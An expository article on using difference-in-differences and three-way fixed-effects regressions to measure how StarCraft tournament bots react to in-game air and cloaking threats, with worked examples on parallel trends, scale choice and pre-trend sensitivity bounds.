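# Difference-in-differences and three-way fixed effects for measuring how AI agents react to threats in simulated games

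## What it means to measure a reaction to a threat

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method that estimates the effect of an event by taking the change over time in cases where the event happened and subtracting the change over the same period in cases where it did not. Economists use it for questions such as whether a minimum wage alters employment. A three-way fixed-effects regression applies the same idea to data with three dimensions, which in a game are the agent, the time within a match and the match itself. An agent here is any program that plays by itself, whether a scripted bot, a trained network or a language model. Amos-Binks and Weber (2023), in *Risk Management*, applied both tools to recordings of a StarCraft bot tournament to find out whether the bots respond when an opponent threatens them.

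When an agent sees enemy aircraft and owns more anti-aircraft guns a minute later, it is difficult to tell whether it built them because of the aircraft or was about to build them anyway.

### What a win rate leaves out

Developers mostly judge game-playing agents by how often they win. In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) classes this as task-oriented evaluation, specifically "peer confrontation". He contrasts it with ability-oriented evaluation, which describes a system by its abilities instead of by the tasks its designers had in mind. Amos-Binks and Weber call the two approaches task-based and ability-based, and they found only task-based evaluations when they surveyed earlier StarCraft work. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models in real-time strategy games, still relies primarily on win rate.

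A win rate is good for ranking bots, but it is a poor measure of how they react to threats, because a bot can win or lose for unrelated reasons. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes a similar point about test scores in general: a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither score shows how capable either system is. ZZZKBot won one of the main StarCraft bot tournaments in 2017, winning 83% of its matches. According to Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, it opens with one of four simple early attacks. If the attack finishes the opponent before any enemy aircraft exist, the match raises ZZZKBot's win rate but contains no air threat for it to react to. Another bot might respond correctly to every aircraft and still lose to ground forces.

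In some games, wins are so rare that the win rate carries almost no information. In *CivBench* (2026), models from four families played 23 games of Civilization VI and won three, and a test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.53). *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) tracked four language-agent methods over 75 episodes of three small games, and none won in the last ten episodes. The small sample partly explains the *CivBench* result. A tournament with thousands of matches avoids that problem and can rank agents quite precisely, but it still ranks them only by wins.

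The "ability" label deserves some caution. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises Hernández-Orallo's view that specialised systems are best tested on their tasks, while more general systems call for ability-oriented tests. A StarCraft bot is highly specialised. Amos-Binks and Weber would reply that managing risk with imperfect information also comes up in driving and elsewhere, and they expect their definitions to carry over. Their study does not test that expectation. It can show how an agent behaves in one game, which is more informative than a win rate but does not establish an ability.

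A large reaction to a threat doesn't necessarily mean an agent is playing well. Amos-Binks and Weber concede that ignoring a threat is sometimes the best move, and they set out to measure only whether agents respond, not whether they should.

### StarCraft and what its tournaments record

StarCraft (1998) is a real-time strategy game, so play continues even if a player does nothing. In a tournament match, two players gather resources, build bases and produce units to destroy their opponent. Each player sees only the ground close to its own units. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so an opponent can spend minutes preparing an air force without the other side knowing.

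The two kinds of unit that matter here are flying units, which many ground troops cannot attack, and cloaked units, which are safe from attack until something reveals them. Each has what players call hard counters, units that exist to defeat it or that undo its advantage. A missile turret can shoot at aircraft and also reveals cloaked units. The Protoss, one of three races a player can choose, have a walking gun called the dragoon that can hit aircraft and a foot soldier called the zealot that cannot. The game is no longer under active development, so the list of threats and counters is fixed and public. Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023), in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, call such a setting a closed world. An analyst can therefore decide in advance which purchases count as a response to which threat.

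Amos-Binks and Weber used the tournament of AIIDE, a yearly conference on AI in games. It is a round robin in which every bot plays every other bot once per round on a given map, and the rounds repeat for as long as time allows. Čertický and colleagues report that 28 bots played 110 rounds, or 41,580 matches, in 2017. The 2020 edition had 13 bots and 150 rounds. Churchill and Kelly's *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition* lists that year's rules: one against one, fog of war on, a 60-minute limit with the in-game score as tie-break, and a final ranking by win percentage.

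Such a tournament produces much more data than the win percentage. The server records every match, and an analyst can use the recording to reconstruct what each player owned at any moment. By dividing the match into short windows and counting each side's holdings in each one, the analyst can track what the agent spent on defence and when. Amos-Binks and Weber used 30-second windows.

It also helps that the same two bots play each other many times, but the repeated games are not exact copies. Since 2012, bots have been able to write files during a round and read them in later rounds. In 2017, the bot Iron, which did not learn this way, led for most of the tournament, until ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which chose their strategies based on earlier results, overtook it near round 85. An opponent that learns may send aircraft because aircraft worked last time.

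### Threat, mitigation, reaction and anticipation

A threat, which Amos-Binks and Weber call a "risk", is an opponent's capability or declared intention that can harm the agent unless the agent responds. It counts as observed once the agent can see it, so aircraft still hidden in the fog do not count. Mitigation is what the agent spends on things that counter the threat. Amos-Binks and Weber compute it by multiplying the number of countering units of each type by the value of that type, then adding up the products. An agent with two turrets worth 3 points each and four riflemen worth 1 point each has a mitigation of 10.

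The mitigation of agent $i$ in window $t$ of match $g$ is $Y_{itg}$. The indicator $W_{itg}$ is 0 before the window in which the agent first sees the threat and 1 from that window to the end of the match, even if the threat leaves view.

The next step is to imagine two values of $Y$ for every window, known in statistics as potential outcomes. $Y_{itg}(1)$ is the agent's mitigation if the threat turns up in the match. $Y_{itg}(0)$ is its mitigation in the same window of the counterfactual match, the one that would have unfolded without the threat and with everything else equal. The difference between them is the effect of the threat in that window. Averaged over all the windows in which the agent has seen the threat, it becomes the average effect on the threatened:

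$$E[\,Y_{itg}(1) - Y_{itg}(0) \mid W_{itg} = 1\,]$$

Here $E$ means an average, and the bar means "among the cases where". The quantity covers only threats that occurred, so it does not measure how the same agents would respond to threats that opponents never made against them.

Anticipation is the size of this gap before the first sighting, and reaction is how much the gap grows afterwards. Amos-Binks and Weber illustrate both with two imaginary matches. In the match without aircraft, the defender owns one anti-air unit throughout. In the match with aircraft, it owns three before it sees any aircraft and five afterwards. If the first match fairly represents what would have happened in the second without aircraft, the gap is two units before the sighting and four afterwards. The defender's anticipation is therefore two units, and its reaction is the two it adds after the sighting.

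Let $s$ be the window of the first sighting and let $D_t = Y_{itg}(1) - Y_{itg}(0)$. Anticipation is $D_{s-1}$, and reaction in a later window $t$ is $D_t - D_{s-1}$. If the agent did not anticipate the threat, $D_{s-1}$ is zero and the reaction is $D_t$, so the average effect on the threatened equals the average reaction.

Anticipation in this sense is narrower than in everyday use. An agent that builds three turrets in every match is well prepared, but its anticipation is zero because it would also have built them in the counterfactual match. Anticipation is also zero for an agent that arms itself because the same opponent used aircraft in earlier rounds. To score above zero, an agent has to detect a sign of the threat during the match, for instance by scouting the building that produces aircraft.

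### Why one match is not enough

Each window shows only one potential outcome. Once the agent has seen the aircraft, it cannot go back to not knowing about it, so the recording contains only $Y(1)$ for the remaining windows. A longer match does not supply the missing $Y(0)$.

An analyst also cannot simply delete the aircraft from a recorded match. The opponent would have spent the money on something else, the defender would have responded to that, and both sides' moves would have diverged from the recording within seconds. As Amos-Binks and Weber put it, "we cannot rewind and fork time". The analyst has to get $Y(0)$ from outside the match, and the two most obvious sources both give wrong answers.

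### Before against after

The simplest substitute for $Y(0)$ is the agent's own outcome before the threat. Suppose a bot owns 2 points of anti-air in window 10, first sees aircraft in window 12, and owns 8 points in window 14. The before-after comparison attributes the 6-point increase to the aircraft.

Suppose this bot follows a fixed build order, a script of what to build and when, and also goes from 2 to 8 points in matches without aircraft. Its $Y(0)$ in window 14 is then 8, so its reaction is zero. Another bot also goes from 2 to 8 when it sees aircraft, but would have gone from 2 to 3 without them, so its reaction is 5. The before-after comparison gives 6 for both bots, so it does not show which one reacted to the aircraft.

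Amos-Binks and Weber give the scripted bot as their example of what they need to rule out. Čertický and colleagues observed that most bots of their time did follow a script, picking a plan from a playbook at the start of a match and keeping to it until the end. Even a very strong bot can produce the same pattern without a script for air defence. Stardust, which won in 2020, built only zealots, dragoons and, as needed, observers (flying scouts that reveal cloaked units), according to *AIIDE 2020*, a blog post by Scott, who wrote a rival bot. Dragoons are on Amos-Binks and Weber's list of anti-air units, so Stardust's measured air defence would have grown along with its army whether or not it faced flying units.

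### Threatened against unthreatened matches

The other obvious substitute is a different match in which no aircraft appeared. Suppose two bots that never react to anything play 100 matches each. The cautious one always has 10 points of anti-air by the middle of the match, and the careless one always has 2. The cautious bot's defensive style makes its matches longer, so its opponents have more time to build aircraft and it faces aircraft more often.

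| | Anti-air held in every match | Matches with aircraft | Matches without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bot | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Careless bot | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Average anti-air, both bots pooled | | 8.4 | 3.6 |

The pooled averages differ by 4.8 points entirely because the cautious bot supplies most of the threatened matches. Interpreting that difference as a reaction to the threat would be wrong for both bots.

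The error can also run the other way. Opponents that learn between rounds, as tournament bots do, may discover that aircraft work best against the careless bot. If the careless bot then faces aircraft in 80 matches and the cautious bot in 20, the two averages swap and the difference becomes −4.8. A naive reading would be that agents reduce their air defences when they see aircraft.

Comparing each bot only with itself removes this error but not the differences between matches. If a match lasted long enough for aircraft to appear, the defender also had time to build a bigger army with more anti-air. Difference-in-differences combines the two failed comparisons by subtracting the before-after change in unthreatened matches from the before-after change in threatened ones. It gives the right answer if, without the threat, both groups of matches would have changed by the same amount on average,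 an assumption known as parallel trends.

Evidence about the missing $Y(0)$ can come from recorded matches, experiments, or replays. Recorded matches are plentiful and easy to obtain, but the opponents chose when to threaten whom, and the analyst has to correct for that. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the threat, ideally at random, so that threatened and unthreatened matches otherwise differ only by chance. A replay restarts a match from a saved state with one thing changed. If the game and the agent allow it, this comes closest to producing the counterfactual match itself.

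## Theory of using unthreatened matches as the baseline

Difference-in-differences needs only four averages: mitigation in threatened matches before and after the agent sees the threat, and in unthreatened matches at the same two points on the game clock. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) count these mild data requirements among the method's attractions in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practising researchers. Inferring an agent's reaction from the four averages requires assumptions, and a short derivation shows where each one is needed.

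### From four averages to a reaction

Let $b$ be the last window before the agent sees the threat, and $a$ a window after it. An unthreatened match has no sighting, so there $b$ and $a$ are simply the same windows by the clock. Write $E_1$ for an average over threatened matches and $E_0$ for an average over unthreatened ones. The estimate is

$$\text{DiD} = \big(E_1[Y_a] - E_1[Y_b]\big) - \big(E_0[Y_a] - E_0[Y_b]\big)$$

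We can replace each recorded $Y$ with a potential outcome, $Y(1)$ for threatened matches and $Y(0)$ for unthreatened ones. This assumes that a threat in one match does not change what an agent does in another, which economists call "no interference". If the assumption fails, the outcome of an unthreatened match might partly reflect threats made in other matches, and so would not be a clean $Y(0)$.

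Now add and subtract the change that threatened matches would have shown without the threat, $E_1[Y_a(0) - Y_b(0)]$. Rearranging gives three parts:

$$\text{DiD} = \underbrace{E_1[Y_a(1)-Y_a(0)]}_{\text{effect after the sighting}} - \underbrace{E_1[Y_b(1)-Y_b(0)]}_{\text{anticipation}} + \underbrace{E_1[Y_a(0)-Y_b(0)] - E_0[Y_a(0)-Y_b(0)]}_{\text{difference in trends}}$$

Under parallel trends, the last part is zero. What remains is the effect after the sighting minus the anticipation, which is the average reaction.

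Economists usually also assume that an event has no effect before it happens, which makes the anticipation part zero. An analyst who wants to measure only the reaction doesn't need this assumption, because the reaction is defined with anticipation already subtracted.

The choice of $b$ still matters. Suppose that in window 9 an agent scouts the building that produces aircraft and adds two turrets, and in window 12 it sees the first aircraft and adds two more. The estimate is two turrets if $b$ is window 11 and four if $b$ is window 8, because window 8 comes before the agent anticipates the aircraft. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that if people respond to a policy's announcement, the treatment starts with the announcement. The drawback of an earlier $b$ is that parallel trends must hold over a longer stretch of the match.

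### The three-against-one example

In the two imaginary matches from Amos-Binks and Weber, the unthreatened defender stays at one anti-air unit and the threatened one goes from three to five, so the estimate is

$$(5 - 3) - (1 - 1) = 2$$

The threatened defender's head start of two units cancels because both the 5 and the 3 include it. Comparing only the final counts would have given an estimate of 4. If the unthreatened defender had gone from one unit to two, the estimate would have dropped to 1, because one of the threatened defender's two new units would count as ordinary growth.

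A regression gives the same number. Let $T$ be 1 in the threatened match and $P$ be 1 in the window after the sighting, and fit

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 (T \times P)$$

Here $\beta_0 = 1$ is the unthreatened defender's starting level, $\beta_1 = 2$ is the head start, $\beta_2 = 0$ is the growth without a threat, and $\beta_3 = 2$ is the difference-in-differences estimate. Baker and colleagues show that the two calculations always agree in the two-group, two-period case, but warn that this agreement fails in more complicated designs, including regressions with three-way fixed effects.

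The head start could come from anticipation or from a difference between the defenders. Amos-Binks and Weber count it as anticipation in their definitions, but their explanation of difference-in-differences puts a different defender in each match, and a more cautious defender might own two extra guns whether or not aircraft were coming. The estimated reaction is 2 in either case. To estimate anticipation, an analyst has to assume that both defenders would have owned the same number of guns before the sighting, or find an earlier window and assume parallel trends from there.

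### Card and Krueger, and threats that affect other matches

Amos-Binks and Weber cite Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage as their model. In the comparison, the wage increase corresponds to the threat and the change in employment to the response. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania just before the increase and again seven to eight months later. Mealli and Viviens (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, reproduce the four averages, in full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant:

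| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | 0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

The estimate is 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 workers, and Card and Krueger concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment. Most of the 2.75 comes from the decline in Pennsylvania, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that employment at New Jersey restaurants would have fallen by a similar amount without the higher minimum wage.

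Mealli and Viviens raise a different problem. Some Pennsylvania workers may have crossed the border for the higher wage, which could have reduced employment in Pennsylvania's restaurants. Mealli and Viviens prove that if the policy affects the comparison group in this way and parallel trends holds, the estimate equals the total effect on the treated group minus the spillover effect on the comparison group. The estimate could therefore be 2.75 even if the policy reduced employment in both states, as long as it reduced employment more in Pennsylvania.

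Bots that remember earlier rounds can create spillovers between matches. Suppose a bot that has faced aircraft before adds 2 extra points of anti-air between windows $b$ and $a$ in every later match, and another 3 if it sees aircraft in the current one. Compared with a tournament without aircraft, the total effect is 5 points in threatened matches and 2 in unthreatened ones. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 2 from the 5 and gives 3. This correctly measures the bot's reaction within a match, because the counterfactual match includes whatever the bot already remembers, but it understates the total effect of aircraft.

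The estimate also mismeasures the reaction if memory affects the two groups unequally. An opponent might discover aircraft in round 20 and use them in every later round. Nearly all threatened matches would then include the 2 points from memory and no unthreatened match would, so the estimate would rise to almost 5. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing matches from neighbouring rounds, if some of them have no aircraft. Memory that adds the same number of guns before and after the sighting doesn't affect the estimate, because the subtraction removes it.

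### Choosing counterfactual matches

The main sources of unthreatened behaviour are other matches between the same two agents, matches where the threat has not yet come, and matches played by other agents.

The most natural baseline is a match without the threat in which the same agent plays the same opponent on the same map. This holds the defender's program, both sides' races and the terrain constant. If the defender follows a fixed build order, that order appears in both matches and cancels out in the difference between them. Amos-Binks and Weber argue that repeated games by the same agents in tournament data are close counterfactuals for one another.

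Even so, the opponent may have skipped aircraft because it chose a ground attack instead, and the defender's response to that attack can affect the measurement. Amos-Binks and Weber count the marine, a basic Terran infantry soldier, as an anti-air unit. A defender that trains marines against a ground attack therefore increases its measured air defence even in a match without aircraft. This makes the baseline grow too fast and the estimated reaction too small.

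Matches also differ in length. A match that ends in window 11 can't be used for a comparison in window 14, so the late baseline includes only matches that lasted long enough. An analyst should compute both averages from the same matches, those still running in window $a$. Otherwise, the loss of short matches could look like a change in the agent's behaviour. Some pairs provide no comparison at all, because an opponent may build aircraft in every match or in none.

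Matches where the threat has not yet come avoid part of this problem. If aircraft appear in window 12 of one match and window 20 of another, the second match can serve as a baseline for the first through window 19. Both opponents were building towards aircraft, so their plans are probably more alike than those of an air attacker and a ground attacker. It is still unclear why the second air force came later. The defender in that match may have delayed it by harassing the opponent, which could also have left less money for guns. The defender may also have scouted the aircraft by window 17 and started arming, which would make the baseline too high. The comparison stops at window 20, and threats that arrive at different times complicate the averaging.

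Economists usually compare an agent with other agents, since each person or state typically goes through a period only once. An analyst could similarly compare two bots that faced the same opponent on the same map in the same round, only one of which saw aircraft. This holds the opponent's program and the state of the tournament constant, but the two defenders may still differ. Difference-in-differences removes a permanent difference in caution between them, but not a difference in growth. If one bot keeps adding dragoons to its army while the other trains only zealots, the gap between their anti-air totals grows whether or not anyone builds aircraft.

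In all three cases, the reason for the threat matters more than the fact that the groups differ. Baker and colleagues explain that parallel trends can hold even when treatment is chosen deliberately, if the choice depends only on permanent differences. An opponent that always sends aircraft against a bot with chronically weak air defence meets this condition, because the weakness is present in both windows. But if the opponent sends aircraft because it has scouted that the defender is temporarily behind its usual build, the defender would have caught up anyway, and the estimate counts the catching up as a reaction. Threats that the defender provokes in this way are a serious problem for any recorded match.

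Baker and colleagues recommend comparing the two groups on characteristics that could influence their trends. For StarCraft, these might include income, army size and number of bases, all measured before the sighting. If threatened defenders were already richer in window $b$, their anti-air might have grown faster even without aircraft. An analyst could then compare defenders of similar wealth. This still assumes parallel trends, but only within each wealth group, which is easier to believe.

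The analyst also has to decide whether to weight each match or each bot equally. Suppose one bot meets aircraft in 90 matches and reacts with 6 points each time, while another meets them in 10 matches and never reacts. The average reaction is 5.4 points per match but 3 points per bot. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. In Baker and colleagues' example, the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, the estimated effect on mortality is an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults if every county counts equally, but a decrease of 2.6 if counties are weighted by population.

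### Levels and logarithms

Parallel trends requires equal changes, so whether it holds depends on the scale used to measure them. Amos-Binks and Weber use $\ln(1+Y)$ instead of $Y$ in their regressions. They add 1 because an agent sometimes owns no countering units. On a logarithmic scale, equal changes mean roughly equal percentage changes.

In the following case, trends are parallel in points but not in the logarithm of points. The matches within each row are alike, so their averages are easy to work out.

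| | Before | After | Change in $Y$ | Change in $\ln(1+Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthreatened matches | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Threatened matches, had there been no threat | 10 | 14 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Threatened matches, as played | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0.55 |

Without the threat, both groups would have gained 4 points. The threatened agents gained 8, so the estimate in points is 8 − 4 = 4, which is correct. In logarithms, the estimate is 0.55 − 0.85 = −0.30, but the true effect is about 0.24. The estimate is negative because the unthreatened agents started from so little that adding 4 points was a large proportional increase. An analyst who used logarithms would wrongly conclude that the agents cut back their air defences after seeing aircraft.

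If instead each group's holdings would have grown by the same percentage without the threat, logarithms give the right answer and points do not. Knowing how the agents work can sometimes show which scale to use. A script that adds one turret every minute produces equal changes in points, while a bot that spends a steady share of a growing income on dragoons produces changes closer to equal percentages. A tournament contains both kinds of bot, so neither scale suits all of them.

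Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when the choice of scale makes no difference. The assumption has to hold for the whole distribution of untreated outcomes as well as for its average. In practice, this happens in three situations:

- The threat is as good as randomly assigned, so both groups have the same distribution of $Y(0)$ in each window.
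- The distribution of $Y(0)$ does not change over time in either group.
- The matches are a mixture, with one part as good as randomly assigned and the other part unchanging.

If both defenders would have kept their holdings constant without aircraft, the three-against-one example would fall under the second situation, and the estimated reaction would be positive in both points and logarithms. Most StarCraft matches are different because armies grow and opponents choose their strategies.

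Roth and Sant'Anna also offer a test that can show when parallel trends cannot hold on every scale. Suppose the share of unthreatened matches in which the defender owns no anti-air falls by 40 percentage points between the two windows, from 60% to 20%. If only 30% of threatened defenders started without anti-air, the same drop would bring their share to −10%. That is impossible, so parallel trends must depend on scale in these data. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied the test to American minimum wages, it rejected independence from scale for 2007–2015 but not for 2010–2015. They caution that passing the test does not prove that scale is irrelevant.

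*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that difference-in-differences should not in general count as a quasi-experiment because of this dependence on scale. The paper compares assuming parallel trends to assuming that a statistical model has the correct form, and notes that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale. Analysts can respond by reporting the estimate in both points and logarithms. If the two estimates have opposite signs, as in the table, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale, and the analyst should explain that choice.

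### What the windows before the threat can show

Nobody can check the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened in threatened matches without the sighting. Researchers instead examine the earlier windows. If threatened and unthreatened agents were adding anti-air at the same rate up to window $b$, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so. A longer history makes the comparison more reassuring because, as a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog points out, extra periods give a difference in trends more time to emerge.

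Finding no difference in earlier trends is weaker evidence than it looks. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) notes that tests of earlier trends can have low power, meaning that they often miss differences large enough to matter. Suppose threatened agents would gain half a point more per window than unthreatened ones even without aircraft. If the standard error of the measured difference is also half a point, a conventional test at the 5% level on one pair of early windows detects the drift only about 17% of the time. Over the four windows after $b$, the drift would add 2 points to the estimate, as much as the entire reaction in the three-against-one example.

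Using the test to decide which results to keep adds another distortion, which Kwon and Roth (2024) also list as a problem in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*. It arises because the test and the estimate both use window $b$. If threatened agents happen to have unusually low holdings in that window, the low value can hide an upward drift in the earlier data, and it then exaggerates the increase afterwards. Studies that pass the test can therefore be more biased than the full set of studies.

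In a game, a visible difference before the sighting is also hard to interpret. Threatened agents may already have more anti-air because they have scouted the aircraft factory, which is anticipation, or because they were on a faster-growing build all along, which is a failure of parallel trends. Anti-air totals look the same in both cases, but scouting records can help tell them apart. If the gap opens only after the agent has seen the factory, anticipation is the better explanation.

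Rambachan and Roth propose measuring the earlier difference in trends and asking how much larger a later one would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose threatened agents' lead in anti-air is 1.5 units in window $b-1$, 2 units in window $b$ and 4 units in the next window, $a$. Difference-in-differences gives 4 − 2 = 2 units. The lead had already grown by 0.5 units between $b-1$ and $b$, which counts here as a difference in trends rather than anticipation.

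One of their bounds assumes that the later difference in trends is at most $\bar{M}$ times the earlier one, in either direction. For these three windows, the reaction lies in the interval

$$[\,2 - 0.5\bar{M},\; 2 + 0.5\bar{M}\,]$$

The reaction is between 1.5 and 2.5 units with $\bar{M} = 1$, and between 1 and 3 units with $\bar{M} = 2$. The interval reaches zero only at $\bar{M} = 4$, so to argue that there was no reaction, a sceptic would have to claim that the difference in trends became four times as large in the window when the aircraft appeared.

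A second bound suits differences that build up gradually. If the lead had kept growing by 0.5 per window, the reaction would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units. Rambachan and Roth let the slope change by up to $M$ from one window to the next, which gives an interval from $1.5 - M$ to $1.5 + M$. With $M = 0.5$, the reaction is between 1 and 2 units. The interval is centred on 1.5 rather than 2 because we treat continued growth as the most likely course.

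Both calculations treat the averages as exact, but the averages come from a limited number of matches. Confidence intervals therefore have to be wider than the calculated ranges, and the R package HonestDiD computes them. This matters especially when the measured earlier difference is close to zero, because the first formula's range then shrinks to almost a single number, although the measured difference might be small only because of noise.

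Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar{M} = 1$ as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the event as after it. That value may be too small for StarCraft. Incomes and armies grow as a match goes on, so two agents that differed by half a unit per window early on could easily differ by two units per window later, even without aircraft.

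## Theory of the three-way fixed-effects regression

An analyst can compute difference-in-differences by hand from four averages, but a tournament contains thousands of matches, and threats appear at different times against different agents. A regression combines all of them into one estimate. The standard version has two sets of constants:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta W_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

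Here $\alpha_i$ is agent $i$'s usual level of mitigation, $\lambda_t$ is the part that all agents share in window $t$, $\beta$ is the estimated effect of having seen the threat, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remainder. Economists call $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ fixed effects, and they call this equation the two-way fixed-effects regression.

The equation has no index for the match because it applies when each agent passes through each window only once. Amos-Binks and Weber point out that it would suit a tournament in which many bots played one match each. In the 2020 AIIDE tournament, a bot could reach window 12 in as many as 1,800 matches. Averaging over those matches would mix matches in which the bot was threatened with matches in which it wasn't. An analyst could instead treat each bot in each match as a separate individual, but then a single set of window constants would have to describe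 the growth of all 13 bots, regardless of their build orders. Adding the match as a third dimension avoids both problems, because the regression can then compare the same bot at window 12 in different matches.

### The tournament study's equation

Amos-Binks and Weber estimate

$$\ln(1+Y_{itg}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W_{itg} + \beta_2 X_{itg} + \beta_3 L_{itg} + \alpha_{it} + \gamma_{tg} + \delta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{itg}$$

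The terms on the right are:

- $\beta_0$, an overall constant.
- $W_{itg}$, which switches from 0 to 1 at the first sighting. Its coefficient $\beta_1$ is the estimated effect.
- $X_{itg}$, two characteristics of the agent: the value of everything it owns and its race.
- $L_{itg}$, the lead, which is 1 only in the last window before the sighting. Its coefficient $\beta_3$ is the estimated anticipation.
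- $\alpha_{it}$, $\gamma_{tg}$ and $\delta_{ig}$, which are constants for each agent in each window, each window of each match, and each agent in each match.
- $\varepsilon_{itg}$, the remainder.

Amos-Binks and Weber include $L$ only when they estimate anticipation, and they measure the reaction as $\beta_1$ from the regression without it. The choice affects what $\beta_1$ measures. Suppose that threatened agents are level with the baseline up to window 10, lead it by 2 points in window 11, and by 4 points from window 12, when they first see aircraft. Their anticipation is 2 points and their reaction is another 2. With $L$ in the equation, $\beta_3$ is 2 and $\beta_1$ is 4, so the reaction is $\beta_1 - \beta_3$. Without $L$, the regression compares the later windows with the average of all 11 earlier ones, and $\beta_1$ is about 3.8, nearly twice the reaction, because it still includes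 most of the anticipation.

The lead also covers only one window. If the same agents had gained their 2 points in window 9, the gain would raise the baseline, which includes windows 9 and 10. The estimates would fall to 1.6 for $\beta_3$ and 3.6 for $\beta_1$, but the difference between them would still be 2.

Race, one of the two characteristics in $X$, does not affect the regression's result. A bot that picks its race at random keeps it for the whole match, so $\delta_{ig}$ already accounts for it. *Fixed Effects Models*, a textbook chapter by Balázsi, Mátyás and Wansbeek on data with three or more dimensions, explains that a regression with all three interactions excludes every variable that stays fixed along any one dimension. The map, the round and the opponent's identity would drop out for the same reason.

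The value of everything the agent owns is a more troublesome control, because it includes the anti-air units. An agent that spends its savings on 6 points of turrets raises both its mitigation and its total assets, so the regression may attribute part of the increase in mitigation to wealth. Leaving wealth out isn't obviously better, since wealth can also affect trends. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio, 2025) shows that when the comparison is fair only between cases with similar characteristics, three-way regressions are generally invalid, even if those characteristics are added as terms. The paper develops estimators that adjust the comparison cases directly, for example by reweighting them.

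### Separate constants and pairwise interactions

The name "three-way fixed effects" can refer to two different regressions. The simpler one has a constant for each agent, each window and each match. Balázsi and colleagues trace it to Mátyás's 1997 work on trade. Amos-Binks and Weber use the larger one, which has a constant for each agent-window, agent-match and window-match pair.

For example, suppose two bots never react to aircraft. One follows a script that adds 6 points of anti-air between windows 10 and 14, and the other adds none. If the regression has separate constants, both bots share window constants, which rise by the average of 3 points. The scripted bot's anti-air therefore grows 3 points more than the constants predict in every match. If that bot also faces aircraft more often than the other, the estimated reaction includes some of this extra growth. Pairwise constants prevent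 this error by giving each bot its own growth curve.

That growth curve is the agent-by-window constant $\alpha_{it}$. It removes the bot's usual build order, meaning its typical anti-air at each moment of a match. Because one curve covers all the bot's matches, it averages over opponents that the bot may treat differently. An analyst could use a separate curve for each bot against each opponent, but would then learn nothing from opponents that send aircraft at the same moment in every match.

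The agent-by-match constant $\delta_{ig}$ removes the agent's level in that match. If a bot opens defensively and holds 4 extra points throughout, $\delta_{ig}$ absorbs them.

The window-by-match constant $\gamma_{tg}$ removes the effect of conditions both players share at that moment, such as a rich map or a long quiet spell in which armies grow. It removes this effect completely only if the condition changes both players' mitigation equally. If a quiet spell adds 4 points to one player's anti-air and 2 to the other's, the 2-point difference remains in the data.

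*Linear Multidimensional Regression with Interactive Fixed-Effects* (2022) explains that even the full set of pairwise constants does not control for anything that varies jointly over all three dimensions. Suppose a bot builds dragoons in half its matches, which raises its anti-air from 2 to 10 points, and zealots in the other half, which leaves it at 2. Its average growth is 4 points, so it grows 4 more than average in dragoon matches and 4 less in zealot matches. No pairwise constant absorbs these differences. If opponents tend to send aircraft against the zealots, which cannot hit them, it will look as if the bot cut its air defences in response to aircraft. The paper proposes estimating rough proxies for such patterns, then using them to weight the averages that the analyst subtracts.

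*The Estimation of Multi-dimensional Fixed Effects Panel Data Models* (Balazsi, Matyas and Wansbeek, 2015) explains that too few constants can bias the estimate, while too many "over-clear" the data and make the estimate less precise. Amos-Binks and Weber choose the full set and call it "universally applicable", citing the same economists. In the original, the phrase means that one procedure can clear every type of constant, even with observations missing, not that the remaining comparison is right for every question.

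### The opponent as the comparison

A StarCraft match has only two players, which makes the window-by-match constants unusually powerful. Call the players A and B, write $Y$ for the logged outcome, and leave out $X$ and $L$ for simplicity. Subtracting B's equation from A's in the same window gives

$$Y_{Atg} - Y_{Btg} = (\alpha_{At}-\alpha_{Bt}) + (\delta_{Ag}-\delta_{Bg}) + \beta_1(W_{Atg}-W_{Btg}) + (\varepsilon_{Atg}-\varepsilon_{Btg})$$

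The constant $\gamma_{tg}$ is the same for both players, so it cancels when we subtract one player's outcome from the other's. Since each window has only two observations and $\gamma_{tg}$ can take any value, the regression can use only this difference. It estimates $\beta_1$ from how the difference changes when one player sees a threat, compared with how the difference between these two bots usually develops.

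If both players have seen a threat, $W_{Atg}-W_{Btg}$ is $1-1=0$ and $\beta_1$ drops out of the equation, just as it does when neither has seen one. A match in which two Zerg bots first see each other's mutalisks (flying attackers) in the same window therefore contributes nothing to the estimate of $\beta_1$, however strongly the bots react. If A first sees them in window 12 and B in window 16, $\beta_1$ appears only in windows 12 to 15. The later windows still influence the estimate indirectly, because they help determine the normal gap between the players in that match.

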